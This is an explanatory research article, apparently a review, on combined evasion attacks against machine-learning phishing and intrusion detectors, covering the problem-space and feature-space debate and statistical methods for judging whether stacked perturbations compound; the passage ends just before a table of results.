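# Combined evasion attacks on detection pipelines: whether perturbations at several stages compound, and how to measure them

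## What is a detection pipeline, and where can an attacker change its input?

In an evasion attack, an attacker tries to get a malicious object past an automated detector by altering the object, or the data the detector derives from it, while keeping the object working. The object is typically a phishing page (a fake web page that collects passwords or card numbers), a malicious program or the network traffic of an intrusion. Many detectors use a machine-learning model, which learns from labelled examples to separate malicious objects from benign ones. Other software turns the object into numbers for the model, then turns the model's output into a decision. The whole chain is a detection pipeline, and any stage where an attacker could introduce an alteration, or perturbation, is a layer. A combined evasion attack applies two or more perturbations to the same object, often at different layers.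 Whether the combination works better than its strongest single perturbation depends partly on what an attacker can change at each layer.

### One phishing page on its way to a verdict

Suppose a criminal publishes a copy of a bank's login page. A detector may begin by looking up the address in a blocklist, which holds addresses already known to be malicious. Blocklists seldom flag an honest page, but they catch only known phishing pages, and phishers move their pages from site to site. A page that is on no list goes to the machine-learning part of the detector. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022), in *SpacePhish*, reduce that part to a short chain:

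x → Fₓ → M(Fₓ) = yₓ

x is the page, Fₓ is a list of numbers that describes it, M is the model, and yₓ is the verdict, phishing or benign.

Each number in Fₓ is a feature, and the step that computes them is called feature extraction. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2024), the journal extension of the same study, describes a detector with 57 features. Thirty-five concern the page's address and domain, such as the length of the address, the number of subdomains and the age of the domain. The other 22 come from the page's HTML, such as whether it contains a login form or hidden elements. Feature extraction discards everything else about the page, so two pages with the same 57 numbers get the same verdict, however different they look to a visitor.

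The model in this detector is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each use the page's features to vote on whether it is phishing. The share of trees that vote "phishing" can serve as the page's score. The pipeline flags the page if its score reaches a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a page that scores 0.83 triggers a warning and a page that scores 0.47 loads normally.

Two rates measure how well this works over many pages. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags at a given threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign samples that it flags at the same threshold. A detector that flags 950 of 1,000 phishing pages and 100 of 10,000 benign ones has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the FPR at the same threshold.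 Phishing pages are rare, so even a low FPR can produce many false alarms. If one page in 1,000 is malicious, this detector produces more than ten false alarms for each phishing page it catches. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat even a one per cent rise in false positives as harmful. False positives thus limit how far a defender can lower the threshold to catch pages that an attacker has altered.

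### Three layers, and the access each one needs

In an evasion attack on this chain, the attacker looks for a perturbation that changes the verdict from "phishing" to "benign". The perturbed page must still work as a phishing page. Apruzzese and colleagues classify perturbations by where they enter the chain: the website space, the preprocessing space or the ML space.

A perturbation in the website space changes the page itself before the detector receives it. It is a type of problem-space perturbation, a term that also covers changes to programs and traffic. The phisher needs no access to the detector, because they write the page and choose its address. The altered page still has to pass through the whole pipeline, and the verdict may stay the same. The detector may not measure what the attacker changed, and some features depend on outside records, such as those of the domain name system,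 which editing the page cannot change. The phisher whom Yuan and colleagues regard as realistic knows only some of the features, possibly none of the right ones, and cannot see the detector's output, so they cannot use its score to adjust their edits.

Edits to a page's content (its text, images, links and forms) belong to the same layer as changes to its address. Both are problem-space perturbations because they change the object before the detector takes it in, and both need the same access. An attack that rewrites a page's text and changes its address therefore combines two perturbations within a single layer.

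An attacker makes a preprocessing-space perturbation inside the detector, while it computes the features, and so needs write access to that part of the system. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a page whose address has 40 characters but whose address-length feature is recorded as 20, with the page itself unchanged. Before the features reach the model, the pipeline checks that they are consistent with one another and physically possible. A recorded length of 20 would fail such a check if another feature put the longest word in the address at 30 characters. Unlike an edit to the page, this perturbation is certain to change the feature vector, but the model may still classify the page as phishing because of the other 56 features.

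A model-input perturbation, which Apruzzese and colleagues place in the ML space, changes the feature vector after all those checks, immediately before it reaches the model. The attacker needs write access deeper in the system but can insert values that no real page could have, such as an address length of zero. This still doesn't guarantee evasion, because a decision tree returns the same vote if it never tests the altered feature or if its cut-off lies below both the old and new values.

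An attacker could also overwrite the verdict at a fourth place, the output. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude this from the scheme because it does not involve the model.

Changes at different layers can have the same effect on the model. A phisher can shorten the real address to 20 characters, corrupt the extraction so that it yields 20, or write 20 into the finished vector. If the rest of the vector is the same, the model receives identical input. A perturbation's layer therefore indicates what access the attacker had, but only loosely how much the score will move. An attacker who can write to the model's input can also produce the effects of the shallower layers, and every phisher controls the page. An attack that combines layers therefore needs the access required by its deepest change. This matters because Yuan and colleagues rank edits to the page as far easier than either kind of internal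 tampering.

### Problem space and feature space

An older, coarser division separates the problem space, which contains real objects (pages, programs, traffic), from the feature space, which contains the vectors that describe them. The website space belongs to the problem space, while perturbations inside preprocessing and at the model's input belong to the feature space. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) illustrates the difference with network flows, which summarize the communication between two machines. It contrasts raising a flow's recorded duration, a feature-space attack, with changing the malicious software so that its communication actually takes longer.

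Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the division its standard mathematical form. A feature extraction function φ maps an object x to its vector, φ(x) = Fₓ. The model gives the vector a "malicious" score and a "benign" score, and f is the first minus the second. In the feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f(Fₓ + δ) negative, or below some −κ for a safety margin. If the model is differentiable, an attacker who knows it can search for δ by gradient descent on f.

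After finding a promising vector Fₓ + δ, the attacker still needs an object that produces it, which is called the inverse-mapping problem. φ usually cannot be inverted, because many objects share one vector and some vectors correspond to no object. This problem is largely absent for images, because an attacker can change individual pixels and compute the gradient of f with respect to them. Software has no such gradient, so an attacker has to search among possible edits and check how each one changes the features.

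That search has limits, which Pierazzi and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- Available transformations are the edits that the attacker is able to make. In software, adding code is often safe where removing it is not.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. Since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, they define this as passing a set of tests.
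- Plausibility means that a person who inspects the object would take it for a normal one. Checking this can require human judges.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that ordinary clean-up steps, such as the removal of dead code or the compression of an image, do not undo the edit.

Meeting these limits alters features that the attacker never meant to touch. If an attacker adds a function call to an app because benign apps tend to contain it, the call needs valid parameters and supporting code, and these register as features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features, η. For an edit T that aims at the change δ, the vector that actually reaches the model is

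φ(T(x)) = Fₓ + δ + η.

The attacker usually cannot compute the side effects η in advance, and the same addition can have different side effects in two different programs. They may help or hurt the attack if δ was a modest change that barely crossed the threshold. If δ was already the best possible change in the feature space, they can only weaken the attack or leave it as strong as it was.

Two theorems connect problem-space and feature-space attacks. First, a problem-space attack on an object exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the constraints that the real object imposes on its features. Second, such a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker also knows valid edits that can produce every permitted feature change exactly. Images come close to meeting this second condition, but programs generally don't.

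Evasion can still be practical. Using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues built working malicious apps that evaded a well-known malware classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app. They criticized studies that change only feature vectors because such studies have not shown that a real object could be changed to match.

### The dispute over feature-space results

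Apruzzese and colleagues accept the mathematics of the inverse-mapping problem but argue that it constrains only attackers who must work through a real page. An attacker who can write to the pipeline can change the feature vector directly, without building a page that produces it. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector that runs on a user's own device. An intruder who has taken over the device can interfere with any step of the detector, and can do so more easily if its code is public. They consider this harder to do to a detector that guards a whole organisation, but do not rule it out. On this view, the earlier feature-space studies are sound if the reader assumes a more capable attacker with correspondingly more resources.

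The reply is correct, but it defends the old results by changing what they are about. A feature-space experiment on a phishing detector then measures what an intruder inside the detector could do, and gives little evidence about an ordinary phisher. An intruder with write access that deep may well be able to overwrite the verdict too, and would then have little reason to change the features. The reply is strongest where the intruder cannot change the output, or wants the tampering to stay hidden.

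Later work on network intrusion detection has refined both positions. These detectors usually watch traffic from a router or a dedicated machine that an outside attacker does not control. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (2024), elShehaby and Matrawy note that outsiders have limited access to feature vectors, and separate the features that outsiders can influence through real traffic from those they cannot. In *Detection of Adversarial Examples by Adversarial Training*, Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2025) applied one attack of each type to normal and denial-of-service traffic, and they urge caution about feature-space perturbations in this field. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, still start from the formal framework's premise that software, unlike images, has no clear inverse mapping.

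Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026) propose a larger change in *What is the Problem Space?*. They argue that much of the work labelled "problem-space" was also outside the attacker's problem space. Researchers would edit the packets in a network recording and run the detector on the result. But the packets are recorded at the router, and an attacker who controls one ordinary computer can only choose which commands to run on it, not change the packets after they leave. Verkerken and colleagues therefore define a host-space perturbation as a different set of operations, run on the same machines with the same privileges, that reaches the same goal. They collected 316 papers, examined the 201 that passed a keyword filter, and found none that had tested detectors with such perturbations.

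Their own test used a tool that guesses passwords for remote logins. On a home network with more than 35 active devices, they trained five types of model on normal traffic plus one variant of the attack, and all five detected that variant almost perfectly. Then they changed a single character in the command, which altered how the tool spread its guesses over connections. Four of the five models detected none of the new traffic, and the fifth detected 49 per cent. When they swapped the two variants, three models detected nothing and two detected everything. The result is less alarming because the training data held only one variant of the attack, and the models' TPR rose above 0.999 once the researchers added examples of the other. Still, an attacker can exploit this failure to generalise without knowing anything about the model.

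In a second experiment, which bears more directly on the dispute, Verkerken and colleagues tried to imitate the changed command by editing recorded features. From their understanding of the tool, they expected a sixfold difference in the number of packets, so they scaled the packet and byte counts by six and updated every dependent feature to keep the vectors consistent. Three of the five models missed all of these imitation flows but caught practically all of the real traffic that the flows were meant to represent. The vectors would have passed a consistency check, but they described an attack that does not occur. This result comes from one tool on one network, but it shows the error that Pierazzi and colleagues had warned about.

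*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), a paper on intrusion detection in industrial networks, goes further and treats it as established that feature-space success rates systematically overestimate realisable ones. This follows from the theorems only if the feature-space search covers every change that a real object could cause, and many searches allow only small changes. The one-character edit changed a flow's duration by a factor of more than four, which such a search would never have considered. Feature-space tests can therefore underestimate realisable success rates as well as overestimate them.

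Giovanni Apruzzese is an author of both *SpacePhish* and the host-space study, and the later paper does not withdraw the earlier reply. Verkerken and colleagues grant that an attacker who has also compromised the router or the detector could attack collected data. They ask future studies that report feature-space results to justify how the attacker gains that access.

### Two meanings of "preprocessing attack"

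The phrase "preprocessing attack" can refer to two different kinds of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues use it for an attacker who is inside the detector and corrupts the computation of features. Other researchers use similar words for an attacker who stays outside and crafts an input that exploits how an unmodified detector processes it. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of scaling attacks, in which an image looks harmless at full size but turns into a different picture when the system shrinks it for the model. Yuan and colleagues make the same distinction between their own category and the "adversarial preprocessing" of Quiring and colleagues, which works from outside.

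The outside version is a problem-space perturbation, which requires knowledge of the preprocessing but no write access to it. A defender can respond by changing how the pipeline handles its input. Better input handling does not protect against the inside version, which is an intrusion into the detector.

Ordinary preprocessing can also defeat an attack that doesn't target it. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) use "preprocessing" to mean a step after feature extraction, and point out that a change to a packet has to keep its effect through both steps. An edit that clearly changes an extracted feature may therefore no longer affect the model's score after preprocessing.

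## What would it mean for perturbations to compound?

To test whether two perturbations compound, an evaluator needs the detector's TPR under four conditions: no attack (p0), perturbation A alone (pA), perturbation B alone (pB), and both on the same sample (pAB). The threshold must stay the same, because moving it would also change the TPR. Epidemiologists make the same four-way comparison to study whether two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, cause more disease together than separately. They have long disagreed about how to interpret the result, and the same difficulty arises with detectors.

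Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 phishing pages, and either of two edits, used alone, cuts this to 600. The TPR is then p0 = 0.90 with no edits and pA = pB = 0.60 with one edit. If the TPR under both edits is above 0.60, the attacker would do better using only one. If it is exactly 0.60, the second edit has added nothing.

A result below 0.60 means the stack beats its best single layer, but it doesn't show that the edits reinforce each other. Two edits that work on partly different pages will together work on more pages than either does alone, even if neither makes the other more effective. To claim that the edits compound, an evaluator has to predict what they would achieve together without reinforcement, then show that the stack did better. The interaction is the difference between the observed and predicted results.

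### Three predictions

| Prediction | Formula | TPR in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | pA + pB − p0 | 0.30 |
| Independence | pA × pB / p0 | 0.40 |
| Log-odds | logit(pA) + logit(pB) − logit(p0), converted back to a rate | 0.20 |

The additive prediction subtracts both losses from the starting detection rate. Each edit alone makes the detector miss 300 more pages, so together they would make it miss 600 more and catch only 300.

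The independence prediction instead multiplies the shares of pages still detected after each edit. Each edit alone leaves two-thirds of the original 900 pages detected, so both together would leave two-thirds of two-thirds, or 400. Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence when they apply it to pairs of drugs. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* gives the example of two drugs that each kill 99 per cent of cancer cells. It assumes that the surviving fractions overlap only by chance, so 1 per cent of 1 per cent of the cells survive both drugs.

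The third prediction uses odds, the ratio of detected to missed pages. logit(p) is the logarithm of these odds, p / (1 − p). Without an attack the odds of detection are 9 to 1, and either edit alone divides them by six, to 1.5 to 1. If each edit still divides the odds by six when both are applied, the odds fall to 0.25 to 1, which is a TPR of 0.20.

Now suppose the stack produces a TPR of 0.35. This is five percentage points below the independence prediction, but five points above the additive prediction and fifteen above the log-odds prediction. An evaluator could report synergy or the lack of it from the same four numbers, so compounding is defined only relative to a scale. A stack compounds on a given scale if its TPR is lower than the prediction on that scale.

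Independence is also a special case of a more general rule. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, give Bliss's original formula, which includes a correlation r between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. In terms of attack success rates, with A the stronger edit, it reads

sAB = sA + sB(1 − sA)(1 − r).

Here sA = sB = 1/3, because each edit defeats 300 of the 900 detected pages. With r = 0, the formula gives the independence prediction, a TPR of 0.40. With r = 0.5, the TPR is 0.50. With r = 1, both edits defeat the same pages and the TPR stays at 0.60. Some positive correlation seems likely, because almost any edit may defeat a page that barely reached the threshold. If a stack's TPR is above the independence prediction, the reason may therefore be only that some pages were easy to defeat.

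### Why the scale matters

In real data, an interaction can be positive on an additive scale and negative on a multiplicative one. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11 per cent for people with neither exposure, 0.67 per cent with asbestos alone, 0.95 per cent with smoking alone and 4.50 per cent with both. Adding the separate effects predicts a combined risk of 1.51 per cent, and the observed risk is 2.99 percentage points higher. Multiplying the risk ratios predicts about 5.8 per cent, and the observed risk is 0.78 times that.

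The lung cancer data illustrate a general rule. If both factors have an effect and do not interact on the additive scale, they must interact on the multiplicative scale, and vice versa. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding interaction on some scale is relatively uninteresting, since it means only that both factors have an effect.

For a detector, the independence prediction exceeds the additive prediction by (p0 − pA)(p0 − pB) / p0. This is positive whenever both edits lower the TPR, so independence is always easier to beat than additivity, and it is also easier to beat than the log-odds prediction. Whether the additive or log-odds prediction is harder to beat depends on the starting rate. With p0 = 0.50 and pA = pB = 0.30, the additive prediction is 0.10, the log-odds prediction about 0.16 and the independence prediction 0.18, so the additive prediction is now the hardest to beat,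 rather than the log-odds prediction.

The additive scale has the advantage of showing how many cases change. VanderWeele and Knol imagine 100 doses of a drug that raises the cure rate from 2 to 5 per cent in one group and from 4 to 10 per cent in another. The rate rises by a factor of 2.5 in both groups, but the doses would cure three extra people in the first and six in the second. A defender who wants to know how many more phishing pages will get through has the same reason to use differences. The drawback is that adding differences can predict an impossible rate. If each edit in the running example reduced the TPR to 0.40 on its own, the additive prediction for both together would be −0.10.

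The log-odds prediction always stays between zero and one, and it comes directly from logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. But odds exaggerate changes in common events. In the example, the TPR falls by a third while the odds fall by five-sixths. *Distributional interaction* warns that the gap between odds-based and risk-based measures of interaction depends on the baseline risk and the strength of the separate effects. The two kinds of measure agree closely when the outcome is rare, but detection is common when the detector works.

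VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative interaction. Evaluators of evasion attacks should do the same and report all four rates, so that readers can calculate whichever prediction they prefer. The formula matters more than its name. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a study of two plant extracts, describes its Bliss model as multiplicative but calculates the expected effect as A + B − control, which is the additive formula. In the running example, the same mistake would change the prediction from 0.40 to 0.30.

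Some findings hold on every scale. If B lowers the TPR when used alone but raises it when A is already present, VanderWeele and Knol would call this a qualitative interaction, and no change of scale removes it. An interaction also appears on all three scales if B does nothing alone but lowers the TPR further once A is in place, because all three formulas predict pA when pB = p0.

### Separate checks can produce a large combined effect

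The combined effect of edits can exceed all three predictions even if each edit acts on a different part of the detector. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that develops only if two unrelated stages both occur, each with a baseline probability of 1 per cent. One exposure raises the first probability to 2 per cent, and another raises the second to 5 per cent. The risk of disease is then 0.01 per cent with neither exposure, 0.02 or 0.05 per cent with one, and 0.10 per cent with both. The risks multiply exactly, and the interaction is positive on the additive scale, although each exposure affects only one stage.

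Evasion has this structure when a page must get past two checks, either of which can flag it. Suppose each check catches 80 per cent of phishing pages, independently of the other, and each edit reduces a different check's catch rate to 20 per cent. The detector's TPR is then 0.96 without an attack, 0.84 under either edit alone and 0.36 under both. That last figure is well below the additive prediction of 0.72, the independence prediction of about 0.74 and the log-odds prediction of about 0.53. Yet neither edit has made the other more effective against its own check. The second edit lowers the TPR more after the first because more pages now pass the check that the first edit targets, and only those pages can evade the detector.

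The Bliss independence formula would fit a different detector, one that flags a page only if two steps both succeed and in which each edit interferes with one step. In that detector, the detection rates multiply rather than the miss rates. Because Bliss independence is not a neutral default for every design, an evaluator who knows how the pipeline combines its parts should choose a prediction that matches.

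### Pages that evade only with both edits

In a stricter sense, A and B compound if there are individual pages that the detector catches under A alone and under B alone but misses under both together. VanderWeele and Knol call the equivalent in epidemiology a sufficient cause interaction, and show that population rates can sometimes be used to prove that such cases exist.

In detection, the proof requires a TPR below the additive prediction. It also assumes that neither edit makes the detector catch a page it would otherwise have missed. In the running example, if the stack lowered the TPR to 0.25, at least 5 per cent of all pages must have needed both edits. Without the assumption, the TPR would have to fall below pA + pB − 1, which is 0.20. Results that rely on the assumption need caution, because an edit can have side effects that make a page more suspicious.

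If the combined detection rate is 0.35, the rates can't show whether any pages evade detection only when the attacker combines the edits. Each edit might defeat 300 pages on its own, with an overlap of 50, and no page would need both. Or the overlap might be 100, with another 50 pages evading only under both edits. Both cases leave 350 pages detected.

Evaluators of detectors can submit all four versions of each page (unperturbed, with each perturbation alone, and with both) and count the pages that evade detection only with both. Epidemiologists, by contrast, must reason from rates because they can't observe the same person with and without a history of smoking.

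### Thresholds and floors

Even if a page evades detection only when two edits are both applied, the edits may not interact in how they affect its score. Suppose a page scores 0.9 and the detector's threshold is 0.5. Edit A alone lowers the score to 0.6, and so does edit B, so neither changes the verdict. Together they lower the score to 0.3, and the page gets through. Each edit lowers the score by 0.3 whether or not the other is applied, so there is no interaction on the score scale, even though the verdict changes only when both are applied.

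The same mechanism can change the rates for a whole test set. Suppose that, of 1,000 phishing pages, 100 score below 0.5, 300 score from 0.5 up to but not including 0.8, and 600 score 0.8 or more. Each edit subtracts 0.3 from every score, stopping at zero. Either edit alone moves the middle group below 0.5, which gives the rates in the running example, p0 = 0.90 and pA = pB = 0.60. Both edits together subtract 0.6, so even a page that scored 1.0 drops to 0.4. The TPR is then zero, far below all three predictions, although no page's score has fallen by more than the sum of its two separate drops.

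Geneticists face this problem when they study mutations. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* explains that mutations can appear to interact when their effects add up in a hidden quantity that is then transformed by a curved function. A threshold is an abrupt version of such a function. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) examined seven experimental datasets with reported interactions among several mutations. Five had nonlinear scales, but after correcting for this, they still found statistically significant interactions in all seven. The scale can therefore distort an interaction without accounting for all of it, and an evaluator needs the scores as well as the verdicts to tell how much it explains.

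Pharmacologists have a further way to guard against this error. Loewe additivity, an alternative to Bliss independence, compares doses instead of effects. If c1 and c2 are the doses in a mixture, and C1 and C2 are the doses of each drug that would produce the same effect alone, the drugs do not interact when

c1/C1 + c2/C2 = 1.

A drug combined with more of itself always satisfies this equation, so it cannot show synergy with itself. Under Bliss independence, a drug can appear synergistic with itself. Vakil and Trappe report that when the response to dose is steep, Bliss independence overestimates synergy and Loewe additivity overstates antagonism. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* treats the two rules as complements, with Bliss for drugs that act on different targets and Loewe for drugs that share a target.

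The same division is useful for edits. If A and B both work by changing the same feature, combining them may only have the effect of applying one of them more strongly. In the page example, if doubling the strength of either edit would also bring the score to 0.3, the Loewe sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and there is no interaction. This comparison works only for edits with an adjustable strength, and many edits are either present or absent.

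A floor causes the opposite error. A TPR can't fall below zero, so once one edit evades detection on every page, a second edit can't lower the TPR further. Suppose p0 = 0.90, pA = 0.02 and pB = 0.60. The stack can improve on its best layer by at most two percentage points, and it can't reach the additive prediction of −0.28. A strong edit may therefore make a second edit look redundant, even if the second would have been useful against a better detector. The score may keep falling after the TPR reaches zero, which is one reason to report both. Testing edits of moderate strength leaves more room for an interaction to appear.

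### Fixed stacks and attackers who can choose

A fixed stack, which applies the same edits to every page, can be weaker than its best layer because an edit that helps on its own may interfere with another. If A lowers a page's score to 0.45 and B's side effects raise it to 0.55, back above the detection threshold, adding B turns a missed page into a detected one.

An attacker who can drop any edit and see the detector's true verdict avoids this loss. For each page, the attacker tries A, B and the combination, then uses a version that evades if there is one. A page that evades under any of the three therefore still evades, so the resulting TPR cannot exceed the lowest of pA, pB and pAB. This limit comes from the attacker's ability to choose, and it holds even if the edits do not reinforce each other.

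Choosing among attacks can also produce large gains without combining them. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes attack bundling, in which an evaluator runs several attacks on each example and keeps the best result. If one attack fools a model only on the first of two examples and another fools it only on the second, the model's error rate is 50 per cent under either attack alone and 100 per cent under the bundle. If n attacks each succeed on a different one of n examples, each attack alone has a success rate of 1/n, while the bundle succeeds on every example.

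The "best single layer" can therefore mean the edit that works best across the test set or the edit that works best on each page. In the running example, the first baseline is 0.60. The second is between 0.30 and 0.60, depending on how much the edits overlap in the pages they hide, provided that neither edit causes the detector to catch pages it previously missed. A fixed stack with a TPR of 0.40 beats the first baseline but may only match, or even do worse than, an attacker who picks one edit per page. A report that compares the stack only with the first baseline can therefore attribute to the combination a gain that the attacker could have achieved by choosing the better edit for each page.

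Goodfellow lists several situations in which attackers cannot choose this freely. They may be unable to see the model's output, they may have too little time, or a service may ban accounts that try many versions. A model with random behaviour may also give a different answer when the attacker resubmits the chosen version. An attacker with an exact copy of the model can often test privately, but one who relies on substitute models can only guess which version will work, so the guarantee no longer holds. The phisher whom Yuan and colleagues consider realistic cannot see the detector's output, so a fixed stack models that phisher better than a bundle does.

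The distinction also limits when a common check on attack code applies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises that an attack is likely flawed if its success rate ever falls when it is allowed more distortion. The advice suits an attack that searches for the best perturbation within a limit, since a larger limit still includes everything the smaller one allowed. A fixed stack does no such search, so if it performs worse than one of its layers, the code may be working correctly and the edits may conflict.

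### One budget or two

Whether combined perturbations can do more damage than each one alone also depends on how much total change the attacker may make. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) compared an adversary who picks the more damaging of two perturbation types for each image with one who mixes both types and may use a fraction β of the first type's budget and 1 − β of the second's.

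Against a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, mixing two kinds of size-limited noise is no more effective than using the stronger kind alone. Suppose the full budget of one kind can lower the score by a, and the full budget of the other by b. A mixture that uses a fraction β of the first budget and 1 − β of the second can lower the score by at most βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. Tramèr and Boneh found that neural networks trained on CIFAR10, a set of small images, behaved consistently with this result.

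The result was different for noise combined with small rotations and shifts, so the kind of perturbation matters as well as the amount. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for a linear classifier in a simple statistical setting, mixing the two is strictly stronger than choosing either one, even when they share a budget. They saw the same difference in neural networks trained on real data.

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) argues that a shared budget unreasonably constrains the attacker, and allows both perturbations at full strength. In the linear case, the two kinds of noise could then lower the score by as much as a + b, whereas combining them under a shared budget adds nothing. A stack of two full edits usually has no shared budget, so its advantage over one edit may come partly from making more changes to the page.

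### The "1+1>2" of image research

Research on image perturbations has its own measure of interaction, which works within a single attack. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, divide a perturbation into units, such as changes to individual pixels, and ask whether one unit contributes more when another is present. If v(S) is the effect of applying only the units in a set S, the interaction between units a and b in that context is

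v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S).

The measure averages this quantity over the possible sets of other units. With only two units, there is one context, the unaltered image, and the formula becomes the additive comparison with v in place of the TPR. A positive result means cooperation and a negative one means conflict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, describe a positive result as "1+1>2", a negative one as "1+1<2" and one near zero as "1+1≈2".

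*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which two altered pixels contribute nothing directly but together form part of a curve that fools the network.

These studies use a continuous quantity for v, which avoids the artefact of the decision threshold. The 2020 paper uses the margin between the scores of the strongest wrong class and the true class, and Zhang and colleagues use the classification loss, which rises as the model's answer gets worse. If v were the fall in score, the phishing page whose score fell by 0.3 under each edit and by 0.6 under both would be a case of "1+1≈2", even though only the two edits together changed the verdict. The result still depends on the scale, because effects that add in the score may not add in the loss. Wang, Ren and colleagues also warn that comparing interactions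 in perturbations of different sizes is unfair, because the value is sensitive to size.

Strong interaction doesn't always help the attacker. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Wang, Ren and colleagues generated perturbations on one neural network and applied them to another. Perturbations with larger average interactions between units tended to transfer less well, which the researchers explain as overfitting to the first network. If this result for pixels carries over to edits to pages or programs, an attacker who tunes edits to reinforce each other on a substitute model may lose much of that reinforcement against the real detector.

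## What happened when phishing-page perturbations were stacked?

Yuan and colleagues report in the abstract of *Multi-SpacePhish* that simultaneous perturbations in the problem space and the feature space can cut the detection rate from 0.95 to 0. They did not compare the stacked edits with what the same edits would achieve if they did not reinforce each other, but their appendix makes this possible by giving results for most of the single edits as well as the pairs. The comparison shows that one edit alone caused the drop to 0, and that stacking produced its larger gains elsewhere in the study.

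### The detectors and the attacks

The researchers used two public collections of web pages. δPhish has 5,511 benign pages and 1,012 phishing pages. Zenodo is far larger, and they sampled 2,000 pages of each kind from it. On each collection they trained a random forest, a convolutional neural network (a form of deep learning) and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. They trained three versions of each model, using the address features, the HTML features or both, which made 18 detectors across the two collections.

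Yuan and colleagues trained each detector 50 times on different random splits of the data and averaged the results. Every attack used the same 100 phishing pages from each collection, all of which the best detector had caught. One percentage point of TPR is therefore one page, averaged over 50 models. The standard deviations in their tables measure how much the retrained models differed, not how much the results would change with another 100 pages.

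The first round of experiments had 12 attacks. At each layer the researchers tried to change the address features, the HTML features or both, so some of these attacks were already stacks. The second round added 66 attacks that they call "multi-space", each of which pairs two edits:

- 52 pairs combine a preprocessing-space edit with an edit to the page.
- Three pairs combine a preprocessing-space edit with an ML-space edit.
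- Eight pairs consist of two preprocessing-space edits.
- Three pairs consist of two edits to the page.

Eleven of the 66 therefore stay within one layer, and none combines a page edit with an ML-space edit. All 66 change only the HTML, so the input to the six detectors that use only the URL barely changed.

The layers in the second round are also less distinct than their names suggest. In the first round, the researchers wrote their preprocessing-space and ML-space changes directly into the feature vector, but they describe the second-round versions as operations on HTML, such as removing a page's forms or footer.

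Finally, they submitted edited pages to eight detectors from the 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, whose organisers supplied ten phishing pages. These detectors, numbered m0 to m7, take a page's HTML and return a probability that the page is phishing.

### The fall from 0.95 to 0

In the headline result, the attack added long visible text in the preprocessing space and hidden content to the page itself. The TPR of the random forest that used only HTML features on δPhish fell from 0.95 to 0.00.

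On δPhish, the hidden content alone reduced one HTML-only model's TPR from 0.95 to 0.00, as the stack did. The added text, which was the preprocessing edit, left the TPR at 0.95 on its own and contributed nothing measurable to the stack. With the hidden content, the TPR fell to 0.03 for the HTML-only neural network and 0.00 for the HTML-only logistic regression, with or without the added text. The three models that used all 57 features still detected some of the altered pages, but adding the text to the hidden content did not change their TPRs either (0.22, 0.04 and 0.17).

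Earlier in the same article, Yuan and colleagues report the collapse under the single edit, which was the most effective of their invisible changes to a page. That result is more worrying because the edit needs no access to the detector. The pair is uninformative as a test of stacking because the first edit had already brought the TPR to its floor.

A second result has the same explanation. On Zenodo, encoding the HTML and changing its whitespace together reduced the TPR of all three HTML-only detectors to 0.00. Encoding alone also reduced it to 0.00, and changing the whitespace alone had no effect.

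The results for the encoding edit also depended heavily on the training data. The TPR of the three HTML-only detectors was 0.00 on Zenodo but *rose* to 1.00 on δPhish. Deleting the HTML entirely, one of the ML-space edits, gave the same two results. The feature extractor probably found almost nothing to measure after either edit, so every page produced nearly the same vector. Models trained on Zenodo would then have classified that vector as benign, and those trained on δPhish as phishing.

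### How often a second edit helped

The random forest from the headline is convenient for counting pairs that compound, because its TPR was high without an attack and stayed well above zero under most single edits. Of the 52 pairs that combined a preprocessing edit with a page edit, six brought its TPR at least two percentage points below what the stronger edit produced alone. The largest extra drop was seven points. Removing forms alone gave a TPR of 0.91 and adding an icon alone gave 0.89, while doing both gave 0.82.

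Another seven pairs gained one point. All seven combined form removal with an edit that had no effect by itself, so the extra point is probably noise. The remaining 39 pairs did no better than their stronger component, and some did worse.

Three of the six larger gains also exceeded the additive prediction, by two or three points, but none exceeded the log-odds prediction. Against this detector, a second layer usually gave no gain and only occasionally a small one.

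Other detectors responded more strongly. The table below gives six cases in which two edits together lowered detection much more than either did alone. All figures are TPRs, and the last three columns give predictions that assume the edits do not interact.

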